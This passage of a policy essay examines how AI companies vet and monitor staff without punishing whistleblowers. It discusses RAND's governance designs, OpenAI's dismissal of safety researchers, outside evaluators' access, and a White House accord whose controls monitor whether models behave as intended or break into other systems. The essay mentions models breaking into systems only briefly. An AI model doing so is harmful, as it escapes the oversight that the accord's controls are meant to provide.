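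A second test would observe what staff do instead of relying on what they say about themselves. Security teams already do this when they send fake phishing emails to see who clicks. If staff agreed in advance to tests of this kind, a company could plant an obvious error in a safety report, remind half the reviewers that it logs their reading and comments, and see which half points out the error more often.

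Whoever runs these tests has to earn the staff's trust. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives reasons employees might hold back even from outside reviewers. Staff who own shares gain when the company releases a model on time, and some may worry that a frank answer would break their confidentiality agreement. The paper suggests remedies such as anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear statement from management of what staff may tell reviewers. The researchers would also have to combine results from small teams before reporting them, or managers could work out who had answered.

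## Rules that could protect both secrets and dissent

Staff are more likely to accept monitoring if the people who run it cannot easily use it against them. Much depends on who decides whether an employee can be trusted: the employer, the government, or a body the AI companies run together.

### Who should decide whom to trust

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US systems that make private organizations protect things such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the electricity grid and payment card data. They then designed three enforceable systems for AI security and compared them with self-regulation. Only the system run by a regulator includes whistleblower protection.

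| Arrangement | Who is covered | Security RAND expects | Provision for staff who report problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a regulator | All developers of high-risk models | High | Confidential reports to the regulator, and a ban on retaliation |
| Condition of selling AI to the government | Companies that want federal business | Medium | None |
| Certification by an industry body | Companies that choose to join | Medium-low | None |
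| Self-regulation with government help | Companies that choose to cooperate | Low | None |

These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to tell which of the seven existing systems produces the best security, and few of the people they interviewed worked at AI companies.

AI companies currently make their own vetting decisions, and there is a good case for leaving it that way. A company knows what each job involves and can act within hours. It can move someone to less sensitive work when the evidence is thin, and a person it wrongly rejects can still apply to a competitor. The main risk of abuse is commercial retaliation, because a manager who calls a researcher a security risk may also be in charge of a product launch that the researcher is delaying. Voluntary standards can also be weak. The US electricity industry ran its own reliability rules for years,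 but some companies did not fully follow them. The industry's standards body asked Congress for the power to enforce the rules, and Congress granted it in 2005.

Only the government can check a name against intelligence files. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways it could do this for AI companies:

- It could grant ordinary clearances to staff whose work matters to the country but is not tied to a federal contract. Only US citizens would qualify.
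- It could run a narrower investigation, for example into links with foreign intelligence services, and give the company the findings. This could cover foreign staff but would need new legal authority.
- It could check names against security databases and return only a pass or a fail.

Chemical plants used the last method to check workers against a terrorism watchlist. The checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism, but the program's legal authority expired in 2023. A pass-or-fail result is quick and reveals no secrets, but someone who fails because of an outdated record isn't told what to dispute.

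DOE already has this power over weapons scientists, and its predecessor revoked Oppenheimer's clearance. The risk is that people could be excluded for their politics. In RAND's regulatory design, Congress would turn a Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI models into the regulator, under a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at what appears to be the same centre, since renamed, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If such a centre also vetted staff, an engineer who had criticized the president's AI policy could lose access at every AI company at once.

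An industry body could set one vetting standard for all AI companies and stop a suspected thief from moving to a rival that does not know about the suspicion. Nuclear power companies share records of workers they have refused access, so a plant can learn that another has rejected an applicant. No such body vets staff for AI companies. The closest is the Frontier Model Forum, through which companies share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

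The obvious abuse is a blacklist. In 2009 British officials seized a private register of 3,213 construction workers that more than 40 building firms had paid to consult. Some entries recorded complaints about site safety. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to employees who accused them of colluding by secretly promising not to recruit from one another. RAND's industry model includes a neutral panel, but it hears disputes between companies and their auditors, not complaints from employees who think their company has treated them unfairly.

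Splitting the power would be safer. The government could warn a company about the few people with direct access to model weights, the company could decide what to do, and someone independent of both could hear appeals. An industry body could write the common standard without keeping files on individuals. The company would still make most decisions, so the rules that bind its own security team matter most.

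### What counts as a threat, and who investigates

Six rules would do much of the work, and all of them have at least a partial precedent.

| Rule | Where something like it exists | At AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of threat that excludes protected disclosures | Executive Order 13587, for federal agencies | None known |
| Investigators who do not report to the managers being criticized | California's SB 53 keeps a report from an officer it accuses | Anthropic's directors hear complaints about the officer in charge of its safety policy |
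| Written reasons and an outside appeal | DOE clearance hearings; British employment tribunals | Nothing known beyond legal minimums |
| A channel to vetted outsiders | Inspectors general at US agencies; the European AI Office | Reviewers such as METR, but with no published right for staff to approach them |
| Limits on keeping and reusing monitoring data | European data protection law; California privacy law, more loosely | None published |
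| Published totals of investigations and outcomes | DOE publishes its hearing decisions, but not its insider threat referrals | None |

A written definition of insider threat would list the conduct that justifies an inquiry, such as copying model weights without approval, hiding contact with a foreign official or tampering with training code. It would also state that reporting a danger to a regulator, a lawyer or an approved reviewer is not a threat. If an analyst learned that an employee had made an unusual download to gather evidence for such a report, the analyst would check that the files had gone nowhere else and then close the case.

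In 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began secretly recording the computer activity of five scientists who had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The FDA had a legitimate reason to investigate, because it suspected a leak of confidential information. But its software also captured the scientists' messages to their lawyers and to congressional offices. A written rule excluding such messages would have required the investigators to stop when they reached them.

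A company can evade the definition by calling the offence something else. OpenAI maintains that it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling information, and no definition could settle whether that was the real reason. The exclusion also protects only certain disclosures. If a company borrowed California's threshold for catastrophic risk, an engineer worried about a smaller danger could still become a suspect, so the "substantial and specific" danger in Senator Grassley's bill would be a better test. The company would also have to guard against spies who claim to be collecting evidence, which it could do by protecting the report and its supporting documents but not a private archive at home.

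The rules could also change who runs the inquiry. The head of insider investigations could report to a committee of independent directors, and the security team would need the committee's consent to open a case against anyone who had raised a safety concern in the past year. Any manager that person had criticized would not see the file. The DOE contractor's lawyer who reportedly pressed a concerns manager to change a finding would have had much less influence over an office that answered to directors.

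This rule would also help catch spies. Investigators who work for the chief executive are badly placed to ask about his private life, and such questions would have been useful at Nvidia. But directors hear mostly what executives choose to tell them, and many own shares. A criticized manager could also send the investigators an anonymous tip about the critic, so they should record what prompted each inquiry and let the committee look for patterns.

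### Reasons, appeals and a way to report outside the company

A company could give people reasons and an appeal without slowing down security, because it could still cut off their access within minutes. It would then have perhaps ten days to explain the decision in writing, and it would keep paying the person while an outside reviewer, such as a retired judge bound to secrecy, examined the evidence. The reviewer could award compensation and correct the person's record but could not order the company to restore access to its weights. For an engineer who costs $300,000 a year, a 60-day review would add about $50,000, a small sum for a company that spends billions on chips.

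OpenAI did not give a reason for the dismissals that was specific enough to test. It cited a "breach of trust", ABC News reported. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) relays the researchers' replies. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. Jasmine Wang says she opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and takes their side, but both statements are easy to check. A reviewer with access to the email logs could probably have checked Wang's account in a day.

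An employer can avoid an appeal by giving a reason other than misconduct for its decision. Los Alamos described James Doyle's departure as a budget cut, and any company can move a critic off a project by saying it no longer needs her there. The appeal should therefore also cover layoffs and lost access, at least for people who have recently raised a concern. Companies can also require staff to take disputes to private arbitration, which keeps the evidence out of public view. Sayidali and colleagues note that the main federal proposals would ban mandatory arbitration in whistleblower cases. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections, but Congress has passed none of these measures.

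Staff would have less need to leak if they had a good channel to outsiders. The company and its regulator would agree on a short list of people, screen them in advance and bind them to secrecy. Any employee could show these people any relevant document without asking a manager. They would read it in a secure room and tell the board or the regulator whether the reported danger was real, without revealing the training method behind it. Because the list is fixed, a foreign intelligence service could not get onto it by founding a safety group.

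Such a list might have prevented two of OpenAI's disputes. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent a document to three outside researchers he had chosen himself. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that the three people dismissed in October were accused of sharing secrets with an outside AI safety organization. A list, with a written statement of what its members may see, would have made clear whether each recipient was approved to see the material.

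The company might still fill the list with friends, or keep their reports to itself. In 2019 the US intelligence agencies' inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. A version of this process for AI companies should let the outsiders go directly to a regulator after a fixed time, without the company's consent.

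### What happens to the records

Monitoring data can harm staff long after an inquiry ends. The FDA collected about 80,000 pages on its scientists and their contacts, and a contractor later posted them on a public website, apparently by mistake. A company that deletes such material on schedule leaves less for a contractor to expose or a hacker to steal. The company would also promise not to use security records in pay reviews or to identify who sent an anonymous safety report.

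Deleting all records quickly would protect thieves as well as dissenters. Linwei Ding began uploading Google's files in May 2022, and Google did not search his older activity until about the end of 2023. If it had erased all its logs after 12 months, it would have lost roughly the first seven months of evidence. File transfer records matter most for proving theft, and private messages reveal the most about people's opinions, so a sensible compromise is to keep the transfer records for about three years but delete the contents of messages after 90 days, unless an investigator has opened a case.

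The easiest way around this rule is to describe every use as "security". AI creates another way around it, because a model's summary of someone's messages may survive after the company has deleted the messages. The policy therefore has to cover summaries and risk scores as well as the original data. Somebody outside the team should also check the team's searches.

Publishing totals would let outsiders see how a company uses its program without showing them how to evade it. Each year the company could report how many inquiries it opened, what prompted them, and how many ended in clearance, retraining, dismissal or a referral to the FBI. The most revealing figure would be how many of the people investigated had recently raised a safety concern. Suppose 40 of a company's 5,000 staff, or 0.8%, had done so. If 6 of the 100 people it investigated came from that group, staff who raised concerns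 would be investigated at more than seven times the average rate. That would not prove retaliation, since safety staff have more outside contacts, which can prompt inquiries, but the directors would need to find out why.

Regularly published totals would have exposed the failure of the government's own protections against reprisal sooner. The public learned how rarely agencies upheld reprisal complaints only because journalists obtained an unpublished review. A company could hide cases by recording them as personnel matters or by persuading people to resign, so an auditor should compare the totals with the list of departures. Small companies could report ranges to avoid identifying anyone. The regulator RAND proposes would publish a similar annual report on security failings, combining data from all the companies without naming any of them.

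### Outside reviewers as new insiders

In October 2026 Anthropic gave researchers from METR employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). A month earlier, according to Koch, OpenAI's Sam Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea." Such access lets reviewers go beyond the documents that a company's managers choose to show them, look for test results that nobody mentioned, and question the people who ran the tests.

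Outside reviewers also count as insiders, and they are possibly more attractive targets than the staff. METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a foreign service that recruited one of its researchers might learn about two rivals at once. Just Security recommends that companies scale vetting to access and look more closely at the foreign ties of anyone who queries unreleased models or runs biological or cyber tests. Outside reviewers who do the same work should not be exempt.

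It is hard to decide who should vet outside reviewers. If Anthropic vets them, it can reject the most persistent reviewer by calling her a security risk. If METR vets them, Anthropic has to rely on another organization's assurance, as the Americans did with the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. International nuclear inspections have the same problem, because countries may refuse individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran used that right to bar several of the most experienced ones. The best available answer is probably for the government or an independent body to vet a small pool of reviewers, and for the company to submit any objection to its directors in writing. METR could then send a replacement from the pool, and the public could learn how often a company had objected.

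Reviewers also need some privacy from the company they are reviewing. If they use its laptops and chat system, its security team can see which files they open and which employees talk to them. They should hold confidential interviews on their own equipment, and company logs of their work should go to someone outside the management they are examining. They do not need to copy the weights, so the same access limits can apply to them as to staff.

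### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers companies should have: internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the other three. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

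None of the four layers covers personnel security or whistleblowing, so a company could meet every commitment without screening its engineers or protecting those who report faults. The controls concern dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and models that break into other systems.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the accord had no dates until the White House published the deadlines below on 3 December.

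| What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring basic company standards for the safeguards into force | 31 January 2027 |
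| Try to convene the independent directors' committee to check on progress | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that the auditors have no fixed deadline, and the board meeting is only an aim. The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Mitch and colleagues found that some scanning tools used for certification in the payment card industry missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes passed. Auditors also have money at stake. Gekker and colleagues disclosed that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI companies and could profit if companies followed the study's advice on auditing. RAND asked independent reviewers to check the study for that bias, which is more than the accord's published terms require of an auditor.

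Two days after OpenAI's president signed the accord, the company dismissed the three researchers, one of whom had been its contact for an outside evaluator. Koch takes this as evidence that self-policing does not work. The dismissals did not breach the accord, though, because the companies never promised to protect staff who deal with auditors. That omission also weakens the audits. An auditor can inspect a control and find it in order if an engineer who knows that her team switches it off before deadlines does not tell the auditor.

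The companies could fix this in the auditors' contracts without waiting for Congress. The contracts would let staff answer an auditor's questions without a manager's approval, and would require the company to tell the auditor within a few days if it disciplined anyone who had done so. The board committee could then ask for the reasons at its January meeting.
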